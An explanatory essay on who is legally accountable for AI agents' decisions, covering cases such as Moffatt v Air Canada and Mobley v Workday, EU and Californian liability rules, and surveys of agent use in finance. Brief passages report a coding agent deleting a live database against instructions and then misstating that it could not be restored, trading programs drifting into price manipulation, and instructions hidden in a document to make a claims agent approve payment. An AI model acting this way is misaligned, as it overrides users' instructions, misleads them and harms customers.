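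Seeded test cases measure whether the reviewer is still paying attention. The insurer could give her a draft refusal that cites four inhalers when the file shows one, and have the software stop the letter if she approves it. Airport software similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Seeding may also help her catch real errors by making errors less rare. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

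A reviewer who catches 12 of 20 seeded errors has a measured rate of 60%, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. Seeded cases also test only the errors that somebody thought to invent, and reviewers may learn to recognise them. They are still far better evidence than a high approval rate, which could come from a careless reviewer or from an agent that is nearly always right. The insurer should also include difficult claims that the agent decided correctly, to measure how often the reviewer wrongly overrides it.

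These designs meet much of Green's demand for evidence, but they can't justify using an agent that should not be deciding such claims at all. They also give a fairer basis for holding the reviewer to account. If she had eight minutes, the full file and a record of catching similar errors, she can reasonably be asked to justify approving the refusal. Whoever set her workload should explain the approval if she had only 72 seconds.

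## Who is legally liable and whom sanctions can reach

If a claims handler harms a customer through carelessness at work, her employer, the insurer, usually has to pay, even if it trained and supervised her well. The customer can also sue the handler, but few do, because the insurer has more money. The insurer can dismiss her, and if she is a nurse on its medical team, her professional regulator can strike her off. If she knowingly passes on medical records without the insurer's consent, she may face prosecution under UK data protection law.

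An AI agent can't suffer any of these consequences, so the law has to reach a person or a company. Holding the insurer liable for the refused hospital bill is easy, because what it owes under the policy doesn't depend on anyone's fault. Liability is harder to assign when the harm falls outside the contract. Suppose the insurer's agent also answers its emergency line, and tells a customer with a fever and trouble breathing that she can wait until morning to see a doctor. By morning she needs intensive care.

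### Why employer liability doesn't cover software

Vicarious liability is an employer's duty to pay for its employees' wrongs. English courts first ask whether the wrongdoer was an employee or in a similar position, and then whether the wrong was closely connected with the work. In *WM Morrison v Various Claimants* (2020), an employee of a supermarket chain had published the payroll data of almost 100,000 colleagues. The Supreme Court held that the company was not vicariously liable, because he was pursuing a personal vendetta rather than doing his job.

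American courts often rely on the Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of the law on people (agents) who act for another person or firm (the principal). Chang (2026) explains in *Algorithm as Agent* that the Restatement treats an agent as an employee if the principal has the right to direct how the agent works, even if the principal rarely uses that right.

An insurer has more control over its software than over any handler, but that control doesn't make it vicariously liable for an AI agent's decisions. Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for someone else's legal wrong, and a program can't commit one because it has no legal duties. The Restatement's official comments treat programs as instruments of the people who use them.

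The customer on the emergency line may therefore be worse off with an AI agent. If a nurse had told her to wait, she would only need to prove that the nurse was careless and that this made her condition worse. With the agent, she has to prove that someone at the insurer or the provider was careless, or find a legal claim that doesn't require fault. The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argued in 2024 that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one. They would judge the AI system's conduct by an objective standard and hold the people behind it responsible. Their approach would remove the customer's disadvantage, but courts have not generally adopted it.

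### What a deployer's chatbot tells customers

A deployer is easier to hold liable when its system gives a customer false information. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned a chatbot on the airline's website. Jake Moffatt asked it about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page on the same website where the airline stated that it did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36, applied within a week and was refused.

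Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information provided by its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It found negligent misrepresentation because the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and carelessly made a misleading statement, and Moffatt lost money by reasonably relying on it. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

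The decision doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada barely explained its argument. The tribunal also heard nothing about how the airline had built or tested the chatbot before finding that it had not taken reasonable care. A court deciding a larger claim might want more evidence. Moffatt didn't need the airline's logs because he had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, but a customer who telephones an AI agent may have no record of what it told her.

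### Proving that a firm was careless

The customer on the emergency line could sue the insurer, the provider or both for negligence. According to a California Legislature analysis of an AI bill, she would have to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her injury and loss. A developer or user of AI breaches the duty if its oversight or deployment of the system falls below a reasonable standard.

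American courts sometimes describe that standard with a formula from the judge Learned Hand. A defendant is careless if it fails to take a precaution whose cost, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

Suppose the emergency line takes 20,000 calls a year, the agent gives dangerous advice in 1 call in 10,000, and each error causes £200,000 of harm on average. The expected harm is 20,000 × 1/10,000 × £200,000 = £400,000 a year. If £50,000 of testing would have prevented most of it, the insurer was careless to skip the tests. English courts weigh similar factors without using a formula.

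Causation may be harder to prove. Suppose reruns show that the untested agent wrongly tells 30 of 100 similar callers to wait, and that a properly tested version would have told only 10 of those 30 to wait. The insurer's carelessness then caused the bad advice to the other 20, so there is a 67% chance that it caused the bad advice to any one of the 30. That meets the civil standard of proof, which is "more likely than not". If the tested version would still have told 20 of the 30 to wait, the chance falls to 33%. On this evidence alone, all 30 callers would lose, although the insurer's carelessness had harmed 10 of them.

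A claimant who has lost only money faces a further obstacle, because English courts rarely impose a duty to avoid purely financial loss unless the defendant took on responsibility towards the claimant. Moffatt dealt directly with the airline, but a customer whose claim is refused has usually never heard of the company that supplied the model.

### When the vendor acts for the employer

In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants have been able to sue a provider directly. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software, and all of them rejected him. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. In 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

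American laws against discrimination at work apply to employers and to "any agent" of an employer. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court for the Northern District of California held that a company can be liable as an agent if employers delegate part of their traditional role to it, such as rejecting applicants. The agent in this legal sense is Workday, not its software. Mobley had alleged that the software recommended some candidates and rejected others, rather than just applying the employers' criteria.

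Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical case in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers who use it don't know it does this. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination, so if the vendor could not be liable either, nobody would be. Lin dismissed Mobley's claim of intentional discrimination but let him argue that the software had a disparate impact, meaning that it disproportionately excluded people in protected groups, regardless of intent.

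Workday might object that an agent must be under its principal's control, while employers can't inspect how Workday's software ranks people. Chang replies that employers keep the right of control because they can override a result, audit the output, switch off a feature or end the contract. Principals have never had to control every judgement of the professionals they hire. On this view, a company is an agent if its scores largely decide who gets an interview, but not if it only supplies a database of applicants. Many products will fall between these cases, and courts would have to look at how employers used the scores.

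The case is still at an early stage, and no court has decided whether Workday's software discriminates. Workday denies that it does, and says that its tools consider only qualifications and do not make hiring decisions. In May 2025, Lin provisionally let the age discrimination claim proceed as a nationwide collective action, after Workday disclosed that its software had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that in June she refused to dismiss most of the recent additions to the case, including a claim that the software penalises signs of illness such as gaps in employment. Mealey's' *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026) reports that in July she refused Workday permission for an immediate appeal, and that the exchange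 of evidence continued.

According to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* page, a judge ruled in June 2026 that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data. The applicants will therefore have to prove their case without some of the most useful evidence. Other vendors may decide to have lawyers direct their bias tests. Such tests can still help a vendor fix its software, but they do little to help outsiders hold it to account.

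Employers will not escape liability if the agency theory succeeds, because they can't avoid their duties by delegating them. The court has ordered Workday to hand over its customer list. *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire*, a note for employers from the law firm Smith, Gambrell & Russell, warns of disputes over which company must reimburse the other.

### The EU's new product liability rules

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if it took every reasonable care. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) expressly extends this to software, for products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Products supplied earlier stay under a 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software counted as a product. The new directive's preamble, set out in the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024),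 confirms that the provider of an AI system is a manufacturer, including when customers use the system online. A substantially modified product counts as a new one, and the modification may come from an update or from the system's continued learning, so an older AI system can later come under the new rules.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. She can claim against the company that built the emergency-line software. If a defective language model inside the software made it defective, she can also claim against the model's developer. If both are liable, she can recover the whole sum from either, and they divide it between themselves. An insurer that only uses the software isn't normally a manufacturer, but it becomes one if it develops the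 agent for its own use or presents itself as the manufacturer by putting its name on the product. A manufacturer can't use a contract to limit its liability to the injured person.

Manufacturers keep some defences, including one for defects that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed, although member states may restrict it. Providers will probably argue that nobody could have found one dangerous answer among billions of possible conversations. But according to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the resulting harm. Manufacturers also can't avoid liability by showing that a defect arose after the sale if it came from a software update under their control.

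The new directive's preamble also excludes information from the definition of a product. In the *KRONE* case (2021), under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. A provider could argue that the agent's advice to wait until morning was also information. The better view seems to be that the software itself is defective if it assesses a caller's symptoms badly, but courts have not yet decided this under the new directive.

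The directive compensates only for death, injury, property damage and data loss, with exceptions for professional property and data. The caller in intensive care could claim under it if she were in an EU country. A customer whose only loss is a £4,200 refusal could not, nor could a rejected job applicant, because according to the preamble, discrimination and purely financial loss do not by themselves trigger liability.

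In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help some of these people bring claims based on fault. It would have let courts order firms to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a firm's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. People with fault-based claims must now rely on the ordinary rules of their own country.

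### When the evidence is missing

A claimant often can't get the records that would prove her case. Courts can hold the missing records against the other side, as the ombudsman did in Mr K's case. The table shows how the tribunal did this in *Moffatt* and what the new directive requires of EU courts.

| What is missing | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The contract terms that Air Canada relied on | The tribunal rejected the airline's contractual defence |
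| Air Canada's evidence of the reduced fare | The tribunal assumed the evidence would not have helped the airline, and accepted Moffatt's figure of C$380 each way |
| Relevant evidence that a manufacturer was required to disclose | The court presumes that the product was defective |
| A logging function that the law requires the product to have | The court presumes that the product was defective |
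| Proof that is excessively difficult to obtain, even after disclosure, because the technology is so complex | The court presumes the defect, the causal link or both, if the claimant shows that they are likely |

To obtain disclosure, an EU claimant must present enough evidence to make her claim plausible. The court then orders only what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an easily understood form, which matters when a log has thousands of entries. The manufacturer can rebut any of the presumptions, for example by showing that the agent gave correct advice and the caller misheard it.

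These rules don't cover every missing log. The manufacturer only has to disclose evidence it has, and the AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months. A claimant normally has three years to sue after she learns of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. If the manufacturer has lawfully deleted the log by the time she sues, it has no log to disclose and may avoid the first presumption. She would then have to argue that her case had become excessively difficult to prove, or ask the court to draw its own conclusion from the deletion. The rule on logging functions also has little effect for now, because the AI Act's logging duties for high-risk systems don't start until December 2027. Even then, it will apply to a product that cannot keep logs, but may not apply to one whose deployer switched logging off.

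### California bars the autonomy defence

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, passed as AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm a claimant alleges. In a Californian court, this rule would have barred Air Canada from relying on its chatbot's supposed independence.

The section does not create liability. The claimant still has to prove negligence or another legal wrong, and the defendant can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or blame someone else. On the emergency line, the insurer could not argue that the agent chose by itself to tell the caller to wait, but it could argue that careful testing would not have revealed the problem, or that the provider had changed the model the night before without notice. A lawyer can recast much of the old argument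 about autonomy as one about foreseeability, but the insurer now has to support it with evidence of what it tested and knew.

Defendants can still argue that others were at fault, which affects how much each defendant pays. Suppose a California jury finds the insurer 40% at fault and the provider 60%, and the caller has $100,000 in medical costs and $50,000 in damages for pain and suffering. Under California's general rules, she can recover all of the $100,000 from either defendant, but only 40% of the $50,000, or $20,000, from the insurer. If the provider has no money, she loses the other $30,000.

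Proposals elsewhere would reach the developers of AI models more directly. Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, has drafted a bill for US states that would treat the most advanced models as products and their developers as manufacturers, unless someone else had substantially altered the model. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan has proposed the CLAIM Act in Congress, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Another draft federal bill, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Neither federal proposal is law.

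An Australian parliamentary committee recommended a broader principle on 24 November 2026. According to *An agent's account of what it did is not a record* (Neely, 2026), Recommendation 22 of the committee's report is that the law must be able to hold a person or company accountable when an AI agent carries out a task for which they would otherwise be responsible. This would rule out Air Canada's excuse, but it doesn't settle how to divide liability between a deployer and its providers, which is what most of the difficult disputes will be about.

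### Whether an AI system could be the defendant

Lawmakers could instead make an AI system a legal person, able to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Companies are already legal persons, although they have no minds. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, so that they could be liable for damage they caused. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the next year, and the Parliament later decided that legal personality for AI was unnecessary.

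Supporters of making AI agents themselves liable argue that a victim would have one defendant and would not have to work out which of several companies was at fault. The agent would pay damages from its own money, perhaps a share of its earnings. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein make a different argument in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They think that advanced AI systems with goals of their own would have more reason to cooperate with people if they could own property and enforce contracts, because they would then have something to lose from conflict.

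Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued in 2017 that such a status would mainly help the people behind the system avoid liability. If the insurer gave its agent £1,000 and the law made the agent the only defendant, the caller in intensive care could win £300,000 but collect only £1,000. A company can already use a poorly funded subsidiary in a similar way, but courts and regulators can at least pursue the directors who set it up.

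It is also unclear what the legal person would be. Thousands of copies of the same weights may run for hundreds of firms, each with a different prompt. If the law punished the weights, firms whose agents had done nothing wrong would lose a tool. If it punished only one copy, the insurer could start another with the same flaw a minute later.

A law could answer the objection that AI persons would have no money by requiring each one to hold enough to pay for the harm it might do. But a legislature could place the same requirement on the deployer or the provider without creating a new kind of person. Legal personhood for today's claims agents would therefore do little to help compensate people, and it would make it easier to hide who is responsible. Salib and Goldstein's argument doesn't depend on compensation, but it concerns systems that pursue their own goals, so there is little reason to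 test it on an agent that refuses travel claims. Some US states have already ruled out AI personhood. In 2024, for example, Utah barred its public bodies from recognising AI as a legal person.

### Duties that attach to a named person

Companies pay damages, and shareholders or customers may bear much of the cost. The law can reach the people who make the choices inside a company by giving them personal duties in advance. Lawyers already have such duties. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers submitted a brief that cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT, and stood by the citations after the court questioned them. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. He did not have to decide whether ChatGPT was at fault, because lawyers are responsible for what they file.

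The UK's Senior Managers Regime makes senior managers at financial firms individually accountable for the areas they run. It has covered banks since 2016 and insurers since 2018. Regulators must approve the people in the most senior posts, and each of them has a written statement of her responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in her area and the regulator shows that she did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position, the regulator can fine her, criticise her publicly or ban her from such work.

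Regulators can hold an individual manager responsible when a supplier's technology fails, as they did with Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB. In 2018 the bank moved its customers to a new computer system, and many could not use their accounts properly for weeks. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, fined Abarca £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to make sure the bank properly supervised the supplier that ran the system. Leaving TSB did not protect him from the fine, whereas former officials who breached the public service code over Robodebt avoided penalties because they had left their jobs.

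A director responsible for claims at the travel insurer could face the same kind of inquiry. If the agent wrongly refused four hundred claims, the insurer would probably have broken its duty to handle claims fairly. The FCA would then look at what she had tested before the launch, what the provider had told her, and what she did when complaints rose. She would have a defence if she could produce test reports and minutes, but would struggle to show that she had acted reasonably if she had never asked how often the agent was wrong. The regime therefore gives managers a reason to find out about errors, whereas under the rule in *Quoine* a firm can benefit from not knowing what its software does.

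It also places the duty on someone with real control. The employee with 72 seconds for each refusal can't change her workload or the agent's prompt, but the director can. A regulator could still make the director a scapegoat if the chief executive had cut the testing budget, so the written statements need to match who actually makes each choice. The regime covers only financial services. A hospital or an employer that uses an AI agent may have nobody with an equivalent duty, and a regulator seeking to sanction an individual there would first have to find out who was in charge of the agent.

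## How these differences affect the adoption of AI agents

Companies that sell AI agents often argue that customers would use them more if it were easier to check what an agent did and clearer who answers for it. Hron (2026), in *AI Is Taking Action. No One Is Accountable*, calls these problems one of the biggest barriers to deploying AI in business. Hron is chief technology officer at Thomson Reuters, which sells AI tools to lawyers, and wrote the piece after a meeting with staff from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. He argues that accuracy leads businesses to experiment with AI, but that whether they adopt it depends on being able to inspect what it did.

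Everyone at that meeting had something to sell, and the article gives no figures. But surveys can test whether firms that can't inspect their agents are slow to use them, as we would expect if inspection determines adoption. Many such firms use agents anyway, though few let an agent make an important decision alone.

### What firms let agents do

The most useful figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the FCA. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms took part, including banks and insurers, and that 105 of them completed the full survey, which included detailed questions about agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. The table shows how much freedom the firms gave their agents. One firm can appear in several rows.

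| What the agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support a person's decision | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with some autonomy, but need human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

The last row represents about two firms. The most common agents helped staff with office work or wrote software. Only 16% of firms used agents to send automated messages to customers. No more than 9% of firms expected to use agents within a year for sensitive tasks such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving customer outcomes.

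The sponsors have no product to sell, but a firm answering its own regulator has a reason to appear careful. The sample is small, and the Bank and the FCA present the results as evidence about the participating firms, not the whole industry.

Another survey seems to contradict this one. CIO Dive reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, found in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents, and that 93% of those gave the agents autonomy. That would be about 58% of all the firms, compared with 2% in the British survey. Most of the gap probably comes from different meanings of "autonomy". An agent that pays small claims under fixed rules has some autonomy, but the Bank and the FCA would count it in the second row of the table, with 46% of firms. Vendors and sceptics can therefore quote different surveys to support opposite claims about how common autonomous agents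 are.

Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* found a similar pattern worldwide, with back-office work making up four of the industry's five most common uses of AI. The law firm Burges Salmon adds in *An eye on AI in financial services* that over half the firms in the survey were experimenting with agents and about 21% had gone beyond a pilot. Burges Salmon thinks these are mostly technology companies whose products have regulatory rules and risk limits built in, so that firms can trust them with "well-defined, repeatable tasks".

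Firms do not necessarily wait for good records before they start using AI. In a British survey, 94% of firms had a policy, principles or standards for AI, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems. Outside companies supplied 53% of the systems that firms rated as highly material, up from 35% in 2024. Only 24% of firms said they understood these third-party systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news article that draws partly on the Financial Times.

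Firms outside finance are even less formal. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) is based on 3,503 telephone interviews with UK businesses and 50 longer follow-up interviews. According to Saxton's *Adoption doubled. Governance didn't* (2026), the survey's main result was that the share of businesses using AI rose from 16% to 32% in a year. Of the businesses using AI, 81% checked its output, down from 84%. Most businesses in the follow-up interviews had no written AI policy. These figures cover every kind of AI, including uses with little to audit, such as drafting a hotel's emails with a chatbot. They still count against the idea that businesses want an evidence trail before they adopt anything.

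### Accuracy, security and cost

Firms may have other reasons for keeping agents away from important decisions. In the British survey, 40% of firms named information security and operational resilience as major constraints on their use of third-party AI, and 34% named limited transparency. The survey is too small for a difference of six percentage points to show which matters more. The question covered all third-party AI, so the answers may be different for agents.

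Concerns about security and auditability overlap. An attacker can hide instructions in a hospital report that tell an insurer's AI claims agent to approve payment, and without good records the insurer may never learn why it paid. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a test in which, within four hours, one compromised agent corrupted 87% of the decisions that depended on it. The test came from Galileo AI, which sells tools for monitoring agents, so the figure is better evidence that errors can spread than of how often they do.

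Accuracy is harder to separate from auditability, because a firm can tolerate more errors if it catches them early. Let p be the chance that an agent gets a task wrong, c the share of errors that someone catches in time, F the cost of fixing a caught error and L the loss from one that nobody catches. The expected cost of errors per task is

p × [c × F + (1 − c) × L]

Suppose two agents each get 1% of tasks wrong and save £15 of staff time per task. One writes software. Tests catch 90% of its errors, which cost £20 each to fix, and each error they miss costs £1,000. Its errors cost an average of £1.18 per task, so the agent is well worth using. The other decides travel claims, and all its errors are wrongful refusals. Complaints reveal 20% of them, which cost £200 each to reopen, and each undetected error costs the customer £4,200. Its errors cost an average of £34 per task, more than twice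 what it saves. The claims agent would break even if its error rate fell to about 0.44%, or if the insurer caught about 68% of its errors.

But the customer loses the £4,200, not the insurer. An insurer that counted only its own money would count a loss of 40p per task from reopened claims, and would keep what it owed on wrongly refused claims that were never reopened. Poor records would make the agent look more attractive to that insurer, because fewer customers could show that a refusal was wrong. Robodebt lasted for years partly because the people it harmed had to find the evidence themselves. Weak auditability therefore deters adoption mainly when the firm bears the losses, or when a regulator or court makes it bear them.

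Trading suggests that poor records are not the main obstacle to adopting AI agents. Trading firms keep better records than almost any other business, yet JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades, 凤凰网 reports. Bad trades can quickly lose a firm's own money or a client's. These firms are not opposed to all automation, because conventional algorithms have placed orders without human approval for decades. Unlike agents, those algorithms are predictable from their code. The article also cites research from the Wharton business school in which simulated trading programs drifted into manipulating prices without communicating with each other. Detailed records of each order would not have prevented that.

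The cost of adopting AI agents also includes paying people to check their work. In the Cambridge survey, 53% of firms spent less than $100,000 a year on AI and still reported high maturity in generative AI and agents, so the technology itself is affordable. But firms can't always afford the people to check it, whom they need largely because they can't otherwise be sure of the agents.

### Why software came first

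Coding agents are among the most widely deployed agents in the British survey, and three features of software work make it easier to delegate. Programmers write automated tests, which can check an agent's change within minutes. They also keep a version history, usually in a program called Git, which records the author and time of every change. Git links these entries by hashes, like the tamper-evident log of a refused claim. Programmers can usually undo a bad change with one command.

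| Work | How soon an error shows | Record of earlier versions | Undoing a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Minutes, if a test covers it | Complete | Easy until the change touches live data |
| Trading | Seconds to days | Detailed for orders, weaker for reasons | Rare without the other side's consent |
| Credit | Months or years for loans, often never for refusals | The application and the score | A later loan may come too late to buy the house |
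| Benefits | On appeal, if the person appeals | Varies between agencies | Back pay doesn't reverse an eviction |
| Medicine | Hours to years, and often unclear | Patient notes | Often impossible |

Lenders, benefits agencies and doctors do keep records, sometimes long ones. But a patient's notes describe what a doctor did, and nobody can use them to return the patient to her earlier condition. Lenders have particular difficulty testing an agent because they learn whether the people they accepted repay, but never whether the people they refused would have repaid. A lender could run an agent for years, see very few defaults and not notice that it was refusing thousands of good customers.

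Tests let firms check a coding agent's work, and they have also made coding agents more accurate, because AI companies can use them to grade a model's answers automatically during training. The popularity of coding agents therefore can't show whether firms care more about accuracy or about being able to check the work.

Changes to software are also harder to reverse than they look. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor, although he had told it to change nothing. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but he did. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, so that the same mistake would affect a copy instead. Its engineers could make that change without knowing why the agent had deleted the data.

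In medicine, renewing a prescription is easier to hand to an AI system than making a first diagnosis. Unlike a first diagnosis, a renewal can be compared with a doctor's earlier decision, and the patient can go to a doctor if the system refuses. In January 2026, Utah announced a trial in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs without a doctor approving each one. Doctors had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and the trial excluded riskier prescriptions such as strong painkillers.

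### American banks and the 2011 guidance

Banks have had rules for checking mathematical models since well before language models existed. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks relied on models that badly underestimated how many loans could default together. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. Under this guidance, people independent of a model's developers should examine its design, compare its predictions with what happened, and keep monitoring it in use.

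Checking predictions against outcomes works well for a model that gives the same output for the same input. Suppose a credit model predicts that 3% of 10,000 borrowers will default. The bank should see about 300 defaults, and if borrowers default independently, the number should fall between about 267 and 333 in 95% of years. If 450 default, something is wrong with the model or with the assumption of independence, and the validator can rerun the same borrowers through the same formula to find out which. The models of 2008 were repeatable and still wrong, but their repeatability made it possible to examine them afterwards.

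A claims or lending agent is harder to validate than a model that predicts default rates. It may produce a letter instead of a number, its answer may change on a rerun, and the provider may replace the model before the validator has finished. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, another opinion article, concludes that full validation before use is "nearly impossible" for such tools. That seems right for a general assistant that staff use for any task, but it is too pessimistic about an agent with one narrow task and a fixed model version, which a bank could test on several thousand past cases.

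The agencies replaced the 2011 guidance on 17 April 2026. The new version, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13, excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It is also much less strict. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), it sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from it. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them, so it probably would not cover a calculation like Robodebt's averaging either.

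In October 2025, the Consumer Bankers Association (2025), which represents American retail banks, told the government that the principles of the existing guidance should apply to AI, and asked regulators to clarify how. Six months later, the regulators declined to apply those principles to the newest kinds of AI. The American Bankers Association welcomed the change as making room for responsible innovation. Both opinion articles in American Banker warn against reading it as permission, because banks must still manage their risks and follow the rest of banking law. For example, an American lender must still give a refused applicant the specific main reasons, whatever software it used.

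It is hard to say whether the exclusion will speed up or slow the adoption of AI agents. Banks that are willing to take risks may see one fewer obstacle, but a cautious bank can no longer use the document to prove to an examiner that it had done enough, and may wait until it knows what will replace it.

The agencies promised in April to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future". The request would invite comments but not itself change any rule, and it was still only a plan in June. That month, The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported that regulators were questioning banks about AI, in writing and in conversation, but had not yet told them what to do.

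### What the FCA expects

British regulators have been clearer about who is responsible for an agent. The FCA set out its position on 24 November 2026 in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (FCA, 2026), a page for financial firms, technology companies and social media platforms. According to the summary in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), the regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible whether the firm built the system or bought it. The firm should be able to show that it understands how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates, and what controls would contain those risks as they arise, including under stress.

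An insurer that relies on its provider's assurances would struggle to show any of this. If the 81% in the British survey are typical, many firms need to do more. But the FCA has not told firms which records to keep or how many tests to run, so a claims director knows she will have to answer for the agent but not what the FCA would accept.

The FCA also wants firms to prepare for customers who use their own agents. When the traveller's agent contacts the insurer about her hospital bill, the insurer must be able to tell that it is dealing with an agent, what she has consented to and what the agent may do. It is easy to write a program that identifies itself as a customer's agent, so the insurer must be able to confirm her permission with her. Firms should also consider whether to accept payments ordered by an agent, and who would bear the loss if an order was wrong.

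Calling itself a technology company doesn't exempt a firm from these rules. If an agent arranges loans or gives financial advice, its provider may need the FCA's authorisation. The FCA plans further work on agents, including an Agentic Policy Sprint with firms and policymakers.

In the same month, the FCA, the Bank of England and its Prudential Regulation Authority published cyber security practices because AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a software flaw and an attack that uses it. Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to* (2026) notes that these practices are not binding. They concern attacks on firms more than decisions by firms' own agents, but they may still affect adoption. One of the American Banker articles argues that, because attackers don't wait, a bank also takes a risk when it delays defensive AI for validation.

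### What insurers exclude and what they cover

A firm that can't prevent every error can try to insure against the cost, but insurers have recently become more careful about AI. Many American insurers use standard policy wording from ISO, part of the data company Verisk. On 1 January 2026, ISO introduced optional clauses that insurers can add to commercial general liability policies to exclude generative AI. These policies mainly cover a business for injury to other people and damage to their property.

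Such exclusions would matter in the case of the caller whom the emergency line told to wait until morning. Suppose she wins £300,000 from the travel insurer, whose own liability policy contains one. The insurer could try to recover the money from the agent's provider, but American Banker points out that AI contracts often cap the provider's liability at twelve months of fees. Under such a cap, an insurer that pays £60,000 a year for the agent would recover at most £60,000 and bear at least £240,000 itself. The exclusion would make little difference to a wrongly refused claim, because general liability policies don't normally cover purely financial loss, for which firms buy professional liability cover.

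The same article cites a finding that American lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. Hardly anyone used generative AI in 2021, so almost any number of lawsuits in 2025 would have produced a large percentage increase.

Insurers have reason to be cautious about AI agents. They can cover thousands of drivers because few of them crash on the same day, but if thousands of firms rent the same model, one bad update could make all of them claim at once. Kevin Kalinich, of the insurance broker Aon, told the Financial Times in 2025 that the industry could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not an AI error that caused losses at thousands of companies at once. Better logs at each firm would help settle claims afterwards, but they would not make simultaneous losses less likely.

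Some insurers sell cover for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays when an AI system performs worse than it did at the start. It might pay, for example, if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. Armilla told the Financial Times that such a policy could have covered some of Air Canada's loss over its chatbot if the chatbot had become worse than expected. The policy would presumably not have covered a chatbot that had always given the same wrong answer about refunds.

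An insurer that covers a decline in an AI agent's accuracy has to test the agent before selling the policy, and the customer has to show the decline to make a claim. Checking 100 answers is enough to distinguish 85% accuracy from 95%, but detecting a fall from 95% to 93% would take many hundreds. A firm that keeps no sample of its agent's answers could be unable to claim for a real decline.

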